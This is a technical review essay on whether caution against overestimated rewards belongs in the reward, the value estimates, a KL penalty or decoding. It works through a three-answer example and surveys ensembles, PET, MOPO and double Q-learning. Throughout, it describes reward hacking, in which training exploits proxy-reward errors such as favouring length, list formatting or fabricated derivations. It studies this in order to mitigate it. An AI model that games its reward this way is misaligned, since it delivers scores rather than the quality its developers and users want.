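# Where to Put Caution in Reinforcement Learning and Language Model Training: Rewards, Values, Policies or Decoding

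## The four places where caution can be applied

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, a reward function gives the result a numerical score, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. Engineers have used this method to teach robot arms to grasp objects, and now use it to turn language models into assistants that follow instructions and solve problems.

The reward that a system optimizes, called the *proxy reward*, is rarely a perfect measure of what the designer wants, called the *true reward*. Where the two differ, further training can raise the proxy and lower the true reward. A common defence is caution, which means any deliberate bias against options whose quality is poorly known or possibly overestimated. A designer can introduce this bias in four places: the reward itself, the system's estimates of future reward, a penalty that keeps its behaviour near that of a trusted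 starting model, or the procedure that picks the final output.

### From reward to action

Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) set out the standard formalism in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*. At each step the system observes a state s, takes an action a and receives a reward r(s, a). Its *policy*, π(a|s), is the probability that it takes action a in state s. The goal is a policy with a high expected return. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, with later rewards reduced by a discount factor γ slightly below 1.

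A move that earns nothing now may set up a large reward later, so many algorithms learn a *value estimate*, or Q-value: the predicted total future reward of taking action a in state s. The Q-values of the best policy satisfy an equation that ties each of them to the next step:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

Here s′ is the next state. The Q-learning algorithm computes the right-hand side of the equation from its current estimates and moves the left-hand side towards the result, a step called a Bellman backup.

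Value estimates then shape the policy. In Q-learning, the policy is to take the action with the highest Q-value. Policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities directly, raising them for actions with a positive *advantage* and lowering them for actions with a negative one. An action's advantage is how much better it scored than a baseline, which can be the average reward of several sampled attempts or the output of a learned value function. Finally, the system chooses an action, using a rule that can differ from the learned policy. A Q-learner usually takes its top-rated action but occasionally takes a random one to gather information.

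Errors pass down this chain. Suppose the system overestimates the value of an action three steps ahead by 1. With γ = 0.99, backups can raise the Q-value of the current move by 0.97, so the policy shifts towards that move and the system makes it. A system that learns online will then try the overrated action, receive a low reward and correct the estimate. It gets no correction if the reward function is wrong, or if it learns *offline*, from a fixed dataset it cannot add to.

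### The same chain in language models

For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and an action adds the next token (a word or part of a word). Many analyses simplify this to a single step by treating the whole answer y to a prompt x as one action. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* that, unlike in robotics, the chosen token determines the next state with certainty, so the uncertainty is about the reward rather than the environment's behaviour.

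In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare pairs of answers and developers fit a *reward model* to the raters' choices. They usually use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers one answer to another depends on the difference between the two answers' scores. A training algorithm then raises the policy's expected score. PPO (proximal policy optimization) computes advantages with a learned value function. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) samples a group of answers to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline instead of a learned value function. For mathematics and programming, developers often replace the reward model with an automatic checker, such as a set of unit tests. This is called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR).

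The last place is decoding, where a rule turns the trained policy's probabilities into text. The rule may sample a single answer, or it may draw N answers and return the one with the highest proxy reward, a procedure called *best-of-N*. Best-of-N needs no further training, so a designer can use a reward model without changing the language model's weights.

### Three answers to one prompt

To compare the stages, this section uses the example of a model that can give three answers, A, B and C, to a prompt. The *reference policy* is the model before reinforcement learning. Raters have labelled 100 answers sampled from it. Each label is a noisy score, and an answer's proxy reward is the average of its labels.

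| Answer | Reference probability | Labels | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 60 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.39 | 39 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.01 | 1 | 1.0 | 0 |

The reference policy earns 0.60 × 0.5 + 0.39 × 0.7 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.573 in true reward. The best possible policy always answers B and earns 0.7. A policy that maximizes the proxy always answers C, whose proxy score comes from one mistaken label, and earns 0. Ordinary training pushes the policy toward C as soon as C appears in a sample. If a GRPO group contains A twice and B and C once each, the mean reward is 0.675. B's advantage is then 0.025 and C's is 0.325, thirteen times as large.

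This is *reward hacking*, in which training exploits errors in the proxy reward, so the proxy reward rises while the true reward stagnates or falls. It is also called overoptimization, reward gaming or specification gaming, though these terms differ slightly in meaning. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, define the *proxy gap* as true reward minus proxy reward, which is 0 for A and B and −1 for C. They connect the problem to Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Early in training, a high score usually means a good answer. Strong optimization then moves the policy towards outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data, where the score depends on surface features such as length, formatting and agreement with the user. Automatic checkers also have flaws. For example, one that checks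 only the final answer gives the same score to a sound derivation and a fabricated one with the same answer.

C's error is easy to detect because C has few labels. A reward model can also be wrong where labels are plentiful, for instance if most raters prefer a confident tone to a correct answer, and counting labels would not reveal that error.

### Why the highest estimate tends to be too high

A proxy can mislead even when its errors are random and average zero. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that a decision maker who always picks the option with the highest estimate should expect disappointment, even if each estimate is unbiased. Ben-Haim (2019) gives the proof in symbols in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's estimate, and its true value is at most as high. The chosen option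 is therefore overestimated by at least as much as the error in the best option's estimate, which averages zero.

With three equally good options and independent, normally distributed errors, the winning estimate exceeds the truth by an average of 0.85 standard deviations. With ten options, the average excess is 1.54. Real differences between the options reduce this excess, but by less than the original paper reported. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, traced the discrepancy to an error in their simulation. When three options lie one standard deviation apart, the average excess is 0.54, not the 0.22 originally reported, even though the decision maker picks the best option 73 per cent of the time.

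Those figures assume that every estimate is equally noisy. In the three-answer example, if every label is equally noisy, the average for C has a standard error about six times that of B. The noisiest estimate is the most likely to be far too high, so a search for the maximum favours the options we know least about.

Good data practice does not remove the problem. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that when a decision policy is learned, optimization can exploit a model's prediction errors even if the model is highly accurate on its training data, a point also made in the older auction literature.

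*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examined 55 papers on data-driven decisions from the journal *Management Science*. All but two estimated the benefit of a learned policy with a method whose results are inflated by this selection effect. Randomized data, well-specified models and sample splitting, alone or together, did not prevent this inflation.

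Q-learning repeats the selection in every backup because its equation takes a maximum over estimated Q-values. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) illustrates the bias with a state in which all actions have the same true value. The maximum of the noisy estimates is still above that value on average. The bias can arise even without noise in the data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) fitted value functions for ten equally good actions to exact samples, and the highest fitted value was still often above the true value because the fitted curves were wrong between the samples.

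### Doubt about the average and dislike of variation

*Epistemic* uncertainty comes from a lack of data and shrinks as data accumulate, while *aleatoric* uncertainty is variation in the outcomes themselves. *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization* (2023) describes aleatoric uncertainty as irreducible, a property of the problem. The uncertainty in C's score is epistemic, and fifty more labels would settle it. Suppose instead that A were excellent for half of all users and useless for the other half. Its average would still be 0.5, and more labels would only confirm the split. A designer who cares only about the average would have no reason to lower A's score, but a risk-averse designer would, because risk aversion is a dislike of variable outcomes.

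A single method can act on both. In *One Risk to Rule Them All*, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022) trained a policy to avoid variable outcomes, as predicted by an ensemble of models fitted to the same data. The models disagree where data are thin, so their pooled predictions vary widely there and the policy avoids those regions. In a one-step example, ordinary value estimates favoured an action outside the data. Scoring each action by the average of its worst tenth of outcomes corrected that mistake, but also rejected the action with the highest average inside the data, because its results varied. The second change benefits only a risk-averse designer, and Rigter and colleagues observe that most offline reinforcement learning aims only at the average.

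*Pessimism* is the narrower response of acting on a lower estimate of reward or value where the data are thin. *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓp Confidence Sets* (Li, Ma and Srebro, 2022) describes a standard version for one-step problems. It subtracts from each average score a margin inversely proportional to the square root of the number of observations, which would lower C's score far more than B's.

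### The KL-regularized objective

Language model developers most often apply caution to the policy. They maximize the proxy reward minus a charge for moving away from the reference policy:

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over answers drawn from π, of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). It is zero when the two policies agree. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty, and some papers use η for 1/β. A policy that always answers B has a divergence of log(1/0.39) = 0.94, and one that always answers C has a divergence of log(1/0.01) = 4.61. A *chi-squared penalty* uses squared probability ratios, so it penalizes large departures more heavily. The same two policies have chi-squared divergences of 1.56 and 99.

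The objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. To see why, substitute π* into the objective. For any policy π the objective then equals β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is largest, at zero, only when π equals π*. In words, the best policy takes each reference probability, multiplies it by the exponential of proxy reward over β, and rescales.

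Applied to the three answers, the formula gives these results:

| β | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.600 | 0.390 | 0.010 | 0.583 | 0.573 |
| 1 | 0.549 | 0.436 | 0.015 | 0.595 | 0.580 |
| 0.3 | 0.425 | 0.538 | 0.037 | 0.626 | 0.589 |
| 0.1 | 0.121 | 0.580 | 0.299 | 0.765 | 0.467 |
| 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.088 | 0.910 | 0.972 | 0.063 |

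As the penalty weakens, the proxy reward keeps rising, while the true reward gains 0.016 and then falls sharply. C overtakes B once β falls below about 0.08. No value of β brings the true reward near the attainable 0.7, because the penalty that restrains C also restrains B. The penalty doesn't depend on label counts, so it would be just as strong if raters had labeled C fifty times. It works against C only because C is rare under the reference policy, and in this example rare answers also have few labels.

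### Coverage

The conclusions a learner can safely draw depend on *coverage*, also called concentrability, which is how well the data represent the actions of the policies under consideration. One measure divides the probability that a policy gives each answer by that answer's share of the data, and takes the largest ratio. The result is 1/0.39, or about 2.6, for the policy that always answers B, and 100 for the policy that always answers C.

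Yin, Wang and Wang (2025), in *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures*, rank the usual assumptions by strength. *All-policy* coverage bounds the ratio for every candidate policy, so in the example the bound is 100. *Single-policy* coverage requires the data to include the actions of one optimal policy, and the 39 labels on B are enough for that. If C's only label were deleted, single-policy coverage would still hold but all-policy coverage would fail. In practice, according to Steier (2025) in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, an online learner can explore to build its own coverage, whereas an offline learner has only the coverage in its dataset and protects itself through pessimism.

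### Four positions and five disputes

Hahami and colleagues take the first position, that caution belongs in the reward. In RLHF the reward is the uncertain quantity, so they replace the reward model's single score with a lower effective reward when the possible scores vary widely. This would lower C's score of 1.0 before training began, and every later stage would use the lower value.

The case for cautious value estimates comes from offline reinforcement learning over many steps, where taking a maximum in each backup can compound small errors. Levine and colleagues describe a family of cautious methods that estimate the uncertainty of Q-values, and Rigter and colleagues list others that lower the values directly. In a one-step problem such as the three-answer example, an answer's value equals its reward, so applying caution to values rather than rewards can help only in problems with more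 steps.

Policy constraints have long been used in offline learning too, and the KL penalty is standard in RLHF. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) gives theoretical support for placing caution in the policy, with bounds for the KL-regularized problem that don't require added pessimism.

Cautious decoding leaves the trained model unchanged and changes how an answer is selected from its outputs. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) does this for best-of-N by adding a pessimism term that penalizes unfamiliar answers. Without this term, best-of-N in the example returns C whenever it appears among the samples, which happens with probability 0.63 in 100 draws from the reference policy.

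Researchers who favour different placements disagree on five points. The first is whether the placements are mathematically distinct. Under the KL-regularized solution with β = 0.1, lowering C's proxy reward by 0.3 has the same effect as cutting its reference probability to a twentieth of its value. This equivalence holds for one formula and one step, and researchers dispute how far it extends.

They also differ in their guarantees, mainly in whether a method needs data on one good policy or on every candidate policy. A third difference is how quickly they respond to new ratings. If a second rater scores C at 0, C's average immediately falls to 0.5, and a decoder that uses the new average can drop C on the next request, but a trained policy keeps its old probabilities until someone retrains it. Evidence that an output is worse than expected, such as this rating, is called a *negative signal*.

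The fourth dispute is about which placement still protects the true reward from reward hacking when optimization is strong and the proxy has systematic errors that can't be detected by looking for sparse data. The last is about applying caution at several stages at once. Two safeguards that respond to the same weakness may add little to each other, and each can hold back good answers such as B. In the best-of-N experiments of *From Curiosity to Caution*, combining pessimism with other cautious sampling rules gave about the same stability as pessimism alone.

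## The case for caution in the reward

Researchers who favour caution in the reward would correct a mistaken score, such as C's 1.0 in the three-answer example, in the reward itself and then run any optimizer on the corrected reward.

One reason to put caution in the reward is that PPO, GRPO, Q-learning and best-of-N can all use the same corrected reward. The other is that a correction to the reward can single out C, while a KL penalty restrains B as well. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that such a penalty does not address errors in the reward model, and that designers want the policy to move away from the reference when they are confident of an improvement.

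### A penalty for scarce labels

The simplest correction subtracts a margin from an answer's estimated reward, and the margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the answer's number of labels. With a coefficient of 0.5, an answer with n labels loses 0.5/√n.

| Answer | Labels | Proxy reward | Penalty | Corrected reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.5 |
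| B | 39 | 0.7 | 0.08 | 0.62 | 0.7 |
| C | 1 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

B now has the highest score, as it would with any coefficient between about 0.36 and 6.4. With a smaller coefficient, C still ranks first, and with a larger one, the penalty is so heavy that A, which has the most labels, overtakes B.

Feeding the corrected rewards into the KL-regularized solution changes what happens as the KL penalty weakens:

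| β | True reward, original scores | True reward, corrected scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.580 | 0.582 |
| 0.3 | 0.589 | 0.604 |
| 0.1 | 0.467 | 0.657 |
| 0.05 | 0.063 | 0.691 |

With the corrected scores, the true reward climbs towards 0.7 instead of collapsing, and the KL penalty only slows the climb. This result illustrates the argument for putting caution in the reward.

The example favors the method because C's error comes from a single unlucky label. If raters had mistakenly given C fifty top scores, its penalty would be 0.07 and it would win with a score of 0.93. Counting also works only when options recur. A language model rarely writes the same long answer twice, and a robot rarely returns to exactly the same state, so practical methods need another measure of uncertainty.

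### Penalized rewards in learned simulators

Two algorithms published in 2020 provided such measures for robotics. Both are model-based, which means that engineers first train a neural network, called a dynamics model, on recorded data to predict the next state from the current state and action. They then train the policy using this model as a simulator. Without safeguards, the policy learns to exploit the simulator's errors.

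Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, replace the reward with

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a)

where u estimates the simulator's error for that state and action. Their justification has three steps. The gap between a policy's simulated and true return is a discounted sum of one-step errors along the simulated path. Each one-step error is at most a constant times the distance between the predicted and true distributions of the next state. If u is an upper bound on that distance, then subtracting λu at every step gives a simulated return that never exceeds the true one. Training on r̃ therefore maximizes a lower bound, and the algorithm's second line is simply to run any reinforcement learning method on it. The resulting policy's true return is at least that of any rival policy minus 2λ times the total u along the rival's path, so the policy does nearly as well as the best one that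 stays where the simulator is accurate.

In theory, λ should be 99 when rewards are at most 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, but Yu and colleagues tune it instead. In theory, u should also be an upper bound on the error, but they use the largest standard deviation that any network in an ensemble predicts. This is not guaranteed to bound the error, and it also penalizes outcomes that are well understood but variable.

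A selective penalty can help when a task requires leaving the data. Yu and colleagues used recordings of a simulated cheetah running to train it to jump. MOPO achieved a return of 4,017, compared with 2,971 for training in the same simulator without the penalty. The best recorded episode would have earned 1,809, and no method without a simulator exceeded 1,070. On standard benchmarks, where 100 is expert performance, MOPO did best on all three datasets recorded while a policy was still learning. It did worse on narrow data, scoring 17.8 on recordings of a walking robot from one half-trained policy, while a method that keeps the policy close to the data scored 81.3. The penalty appears to have hurt on one hopping dataset, where the score was 23.7 with it and 56.0 without it.

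*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a threshold instead of a graded penalty. A detector marks each state-action pair as known if the simulator is guaranteed to be accurate there, and as unknown otherwise. Any unknown action sends the simulated robot to a state called HALT, which it can never leave and where it receives a reward of −κ at every step. Known actions keep their ordinary rewards. If the detector in the three-answer example required five labels, A and B would keep their 0.5 and 0.7, and C would lead to HALT. Kidambi and colleagues prove that no policy's value in this pessimistic simulator can exceed its true value by more than a small modelling error. MOReL had the best result in 12 of 20 benchmark settings, against 5 for the best earlier algorithm.

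*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) groups MOPO with methods that subtract a bonus for uncertainty, and MOReL with methods that end an episode early. Yu and colleagues argue for subtraction because it lets a policy take a few risky actions and return to familiar states without ending the episode. Both approaches remain in use. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) combines MOPO's penalty with PPO to train real robots. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps MOReL's absorbing state but gives it a reward of zero.

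The main error in these methods is in the simulator, but they apply the penalty to the reward because every optimizer uses the reward. For a language model, the reward is the doubtful part, so the error and the correction are both there.

### Scores from several reward models

With language models, researchers usually use disagreement among several reward models in place of a label count. *RewardUQ* (2026), an overview of uncertainty methods, describes such ensembles as the predominant approach. In *Towards Reliable Alignment*, Banerjee and Gopalan (2024) trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings and found that they gave widely different scores to one ordinary answer about who created Superman. The labels had not determined that answer's score, and training a single model would not have revealed this.

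Differences between reward models' predictions can produce caution that nobody programmed. In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021) trained networks to predict rewards for labelling handwritten digits. A correct label earned 1 and a wrong one 0, while an eleventh action, which they liken to asking for help, always earned 0.25. They then tested policies on pictures of clothing. A policy trained on one network's predictions chose the eleventh action less than 2 per cent of the time. A policy trained against the worst of 20 sampled networks chose it for 89 per cent of the clothing pictures when it planned for each picture separately, and still classified at least 96 per cent of digits correctly. All the networks had learned that the eleventh action earns 0.25, but their predictions for the other actions differed on clothing. When one policy had to serve all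 the clothing pictures at once, it chose the eleventh action only 29 per cent of the time.

A designer still has to turn several scores into one. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules:

- the mean of the scores
- the worst case, meaning the lowest score
- the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores

They do not count the mean as cautious, since one member that greatly overrates an answer can still pull it up.

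Hahami and colleagues derived a single formula that contains all three. Hahami and colleagues imagine an adversary who picks the distribution of possible rewards for an answer. The adversary wants the average to be low but pays β times the KL divergence from the distribution p that the designer believes. The adversary's best choice multiplies each reward's probability by exp(−r/β) and rescales, and the resulting effective reward is

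r̃ = −β log E[exp(−r/β)]

where the average E is taken over p. When β is very large the adversary can change nothing and the formula gives the mean. As β approaches zero it gives the worst case. If p is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the formula equals μ − σ²/(2β), which is the variance rule with λ fixed at 1/(2β).

Suppose five reward models score C at 1.4, 1.2, 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, and all score B at 0.7. The sample variance of C's scores is 0.1.

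| Rule | Score for C | Higher-scoring answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00 | C |
| Variance penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.95 | C |
| Formula, β = 0.1 | 0.75 | C |
| Worst case | 0.60 | B |
| Variance penalty, λ = 1/(2β) = 5 | 0.50 | B |

The last score is lower than that of any member. Hahami and colleagues warn that at small β the variance rule can give a value lower than any weighted average of the members' scores. They still recommend it as a default for small ensembles, because a handful of scores gives a poor estimate of anything beyond the mean and variance. Even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71 per cent for five members.

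At β = 0.1 the formula still scores C slightly above B, so a system that picked the highest score would return C. But the formula is designed for the KL-regularized objective, which also takes C's rarity into account. Under that objective, replacing the mean with the formula cuts C's probability from 0.30 to 0.03 and raises the expected true reward from 0.47 to 0.64. With the formula, C's probability stays below a twentieth of B's at every β, whereas with the mean C can become more likely than B.

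The case for pessimism, and so for the minus sign, comes from the optimizer's curse rather than the derivation. Hahami and colleagues treat the reward as unknown, average over it in a standard Bayesian way, and get an optimistic counterpart, +β log E[exp(r/β)], which raises C's score to 1.25.

### What the ensemble experiments found

Coste and colleagues ran their comparison in an artificial setting where they could measure the true reward. A 7-billion-parameter reward model took the place of the human rater, and they flipped a quarter of its labels to imitate disagreement between people. They trained five small reward models on these labels, varying only the random seed, and used them to guide a language model with 1.4 billion parameters.

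For best-of-N with up to 12,500 samples, the worst-case and variance rules showed no overoptimization, but taking the mean did when the labels were noisy. Ensembles improved the final true reward over single reward models by about 30 per cent with clean labels and 75 per cent with noisy ones. With PPO, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of strength 0.01 eliminated it without visibly reducing performance. A single reward model needed a KL penalty twenty times stronger to eliminate overoptimization, and this reduced performance. An ensemble of four reward models was enough to get most of the benefit.

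Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less hopeful conclusion using human preference data. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. All 25 were about equally accurate on held-out data. Yet when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time. Models that shared their pretraining agreed more often, including when they overrated an answer.

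Ensembles of reward models worked better when their members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in fine-tuning. On a summarization task, best-of-N with a single reward model beat the starting policy 85.3 per cent of the time. An ensemble of five reward models that differed only in fine-tuning raised this to 87.3 per cent, and five with separate pretraining raised it to 90 per cent. Under PPO, reward hacking still occurred with some ensembles, but least often with those whose members were pretrained separately.

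The two studies also disagree about which rule works best. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the mean was best or nearly best in most comparisons and that the worst-case rule, which takes the minimum score, was inferior. Hahami and colleagues suggest that the minimum performs poorly when members are few or alike because it discards every score but one. The minimum can also fail because Bradley–Terry training fixes only the differences between a member's scores for the same prompt. One member may therefore score every answer to a prompt three points higher than another, in which case the minimum is always the lower-scoring member's score. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each compared pair towards zero.

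This kind of caution helps only when uncertainty differs between answers, because lowering every score by the same amount leaves the ranking unchanged. Banerjee and Gopalan tested this in a simulation with 1,000 options, limiting policy changes more strictly for options with uncertain rewards. When the variances of the reward estimates ranged from 3 to 100, the cautious policy had the same average return as the ordinary one, but the standard deviation of its return was 0.04 instead of 0.13. When they ranged only from 70 to 100, the two policies performed almost identically.

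### A reward model trained to be pessimistic

An ensemble measures uncertainty and then subtracts it, whereas pessimistic reward fine-tuning (PET) builds the caution into one reward model. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) look for the reward model that gives the lowest relative score to the answers it ranks highest, while still predicting the raters' choices well.

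1. Train an ordinary reward model on the preference data.
2. For a batch of prompts, draw n answers to each from a base policy and keep the one that the current reward model scores highest.
3. Draw a comparison answer to each prompt from the reference policy.
4. Compute a loss with two parts: the kept answer's score minus the comparison answer's score, and a weighted charge for mispredicting the raters' choices.
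5. Adjust the reward model to reduce this loss, and repeat from step 2.
6. Optimize the policy on the final reward model, with no KL penalty.

Formally, this is an adversarial problem in which the policy is trained to get high scores and the reward model is trained to lower them. Such training tends to be unstable because each update to one model changes the other's objective. With Best-of-N, only the reward model needs training, because picking the sample it scores highest is exactly optimal under that model among all policies that pick one of N samples.

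In the three-answer example, C is the kept answer whenever it appears in the sample. The first part of the loss therefore lowers C's score, with only one label pulling it back up, until C no longer scores higher than B. B then becomes the kept answer, but 39 labels keep its score from falling.

Xu and colleagues tested PET on summarizing online posts, with policies and reward models of about a billion parameters. A larger language model judged each summary against one written by a person.

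| Reward model used by PPO | Win rate with KL penalty | Win rate without | KL divergence without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| PET | 36.0% | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without a KL penalty, training with the ordinary reward model led to collapse, but training with PET did not. PET's policy ended far from the reference, with a divergence of 114, compared with about 9 for ordinary PPO with the penalty. Xu and colleagues conclude that distance from the reference is a poor sign of reward hacking and that the penalty excludes good policies. A later version of the paper is titled *Learning a Pessimistic Reward in RLHF: KL Regularization is Not Necessary*.

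The table supports that claim for this task, but PET's 40.8 per cent is barely above the standard recipe's 40.2. PET's advantage was clearer on a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, where it scored 98.3, against 91.8 for PPO with a KL penalty and 95.0 for the best rival method. The model that graded this second task had also produced the training labels. PET also raised the win rate of best-of-64 summaries from 32.0 per cent to 39.2. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only small models on a few tasks. Their theorem that PET competes with any best-of-N policy the data cover assumes that the reward model can represent the true reward.

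### Errors that all the members share

The main objection to reward ensembles is that their members can make the same mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues documented five failures that every member rewarded, even in ensembles whose members were pretrained separately. When they trained an assistant for helpfulness, the share of answers formatted as lists rose to about half, although lists made up roughly 8 per cent of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the data. Summaries doubled in length and copied twice as much of the source text. When they trained for factual consistency instead, summaries became shorter and dropped their numbers.

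Disagreement among the reward models in an ensemble is a good measure of uncertainty when familiar answers are close in quality. But far from the training data, the models may all extrapolate in the same direction, and optimization moves the policy into those regions.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put the objection in mathematical form. Let J reward models have errors with variance σ² and average correlation ρ. The error of their mean score then has variance

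σ² · (1/J + ρ · (J − 1)/J)

With ρ = 0.5, averaging five members reduces the variance only to 0.6σ², as 1.7 independent members would, and adding more members can never do better than two independent ones. The expected disagreement is σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J, which shrinks as the members' errors become more correlated. A variance penalty is therefore largest when the errors are independent and averaging already removes most of them, and it vanishes when all the members make the same mistake.

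If all five reward models score C at exactly 1.0, the mean, the worst case, the variance rule and the unifying formula all return 1.0, and C wins. Afrin and Shihab prove that no method can detect a shared error from the scores alone, because the scores would be the same if an answer's true quality were higher by some amount and every model's error were lower by that amount.

*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) examines a parallel case in robotics, a simulator whose five prediction heads share one network. Because the heads receive the same internal state, the spread of their predictions cannot reflect uncertainty that the shared network does not represent. Five separately trained networks improved the ratio of actual error to predicted spread by a factor of 2.0 on forecasts 100 steps ahead. But they had 3.5 times as many parameters, and the comparison at equal size was too weak to confirm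 a gain.

Ensembles designed to save compute in language models have the same design. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that one reward model with three heads reached a true reward similar to that of three separate models. This result is encouraging for saving compute, but it is weak evidence about shared errors, because three models fine-tuned from the same base may also share most of their errors.

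### Replies to the objection

One reply is to make the ensemble members more different. Pretraining them separately does this, but few developers would spend that much on a reward model. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) seek variety within one network. They copy parts of a fine-tuned language model into eight "experts", one that is always active and seven that specialize. They train these experts on preference data, then merge them into a single reward model by taking a weighted average of their parameters. In PPO training with a 1.1-billion-parameter model, versions that used four or six specialists at a time generally reached higher true-reward scores than ensembles using the mean, worst-case or variance rules. On one test of helpfulness preferences, the merged model with six active specialists was right 57.6 per cent of the time, against 55.0 per cent for the best ensemble.

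This is weak evidence against the objection. The experts start as copies of one network and train on the same dataset, and merging them removes the disagreement that a cautious rule would use. True-reward scores still declined after their peak. The model that produced those scores was also trained on the same preference data, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that such graders can miss reward hacking that an independent grader detects.

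A second reply is to replace the ensemble with a distributional reward model, which outputs a range of possible rewards for each answer. Hahami and colleagues favour a version that treats only the weights of the network's last layer as uncertain, which yields a mean and a variance in one pass. Other versions learn the whole distribution and optimize its lower end. *RewardUQ* also lists models that predict a variance directly, but these capture aleatoric uncertainty, so they would penalize an answer that users disagree about, no matter how many labels it had.

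A distribution helps only if it is wider when less is known. Hahami and colleagues note that standard training makes this harder because it records a 51 per cent preference and a 99 per cent preference as the same label, and they suggest training on graded preferences instead. Even with graded preferences, fifty mistaken labels for C would produce a narrow distribution around the wrong value.

PET does not depend on disagreement within an ensemble. It searches for the responses that the reward model scores highest and lowers their scores as far as it can while still fitting the preference data. It can therefore correct an error that every member of an ensemble would share, provided the error comes from extrapolating beyond the data. For example, the raters studied by Eisenstein and colleagues preferred slightly longer summaries, and the reward models extended that preference to much longer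 ones. The later version of the PET paper reports that ordinary reward models favoured long responses and that those fine-tuned with PET showed little such bias. PET cannot correct an error that the raters make consistently, because lowering the mistaken score would then contradict the preference data.

For errors of that kind, the proof by Afrin and Shihab leaves two options: an assumption about the structure of the errors, or a measure of quality from outside the ensemble. They add that one outside judge is not enough, because noise in its scores cannot be distinguished from an error that all the members share. Two outside measures with unrelated errors, such as an exact checker and a separate judge, make it possible to separate the noise from the shared error.

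## The case for caution in value estimates

Correcting the reward protects a learner against mistakes in the reward, but in a task with many steps, the learner can go wrong even when every reward it has seen is accurate. This can happen because it computes value estimates from other value estimates, which is called *bootstrapping*. Researchers who favour caution in value estimates argue for making the correction in the backup, the step that updates each estimate, because errors enter and accumulate there.

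### How small errors grow

Suppose a state offers m equally good actions, and the learner's estimates of their values contain random errors spread evenly between −e and +e. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by an average of e(m − 1)/(m + 1). With three actions and errors of up to 0.1, the average excess is 0.05.

In a hypothetical long corridor, the learner has three such actions at every step, all leading to the same next state. It knows every reward exactly, and γ is 0.99. Each backup adds a new excess of 0.05 to 0.99 times the next state's excess.

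| Steps remaining | Average overestimate of the state's value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 3.17 |
| No limit | 5.00 |

In the long run the overestimate is a hundred times the original excess, although the rewards contain no error.

The same paper proves that if the estimates for m equally good actions are right on average but have a mean squared error of C, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by at least √(C/(m − 1)), even if the errors are not independent.

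In the corridor the excess does no harm, because all three actions share it. It causes bad decisions when it differs between actions, and the paper found signs of this in Atari games. The network's value estimates ended well above the returns it earned, even though the games are deterministic and the network was flexible, which should have favoured accurate estimates. In two games with extreme overestimates, its scores fell when the overestimation began.

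Double Q-learning reduces the bias by choosing an action with one set of estimates and scoring it with another. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, found this less effective in actor-critic methods, which train a policy (the actor) on the estimates of a value network (the critic). They proposed training two critics and using the lower estimate in each backup. This can make estimates too low, but they argue that underestimates do less damage because the policy avoids undervalued actions, so those errors rarely spread. The policy favors overvalued actions, and backups then carry the errors to earlier steps.

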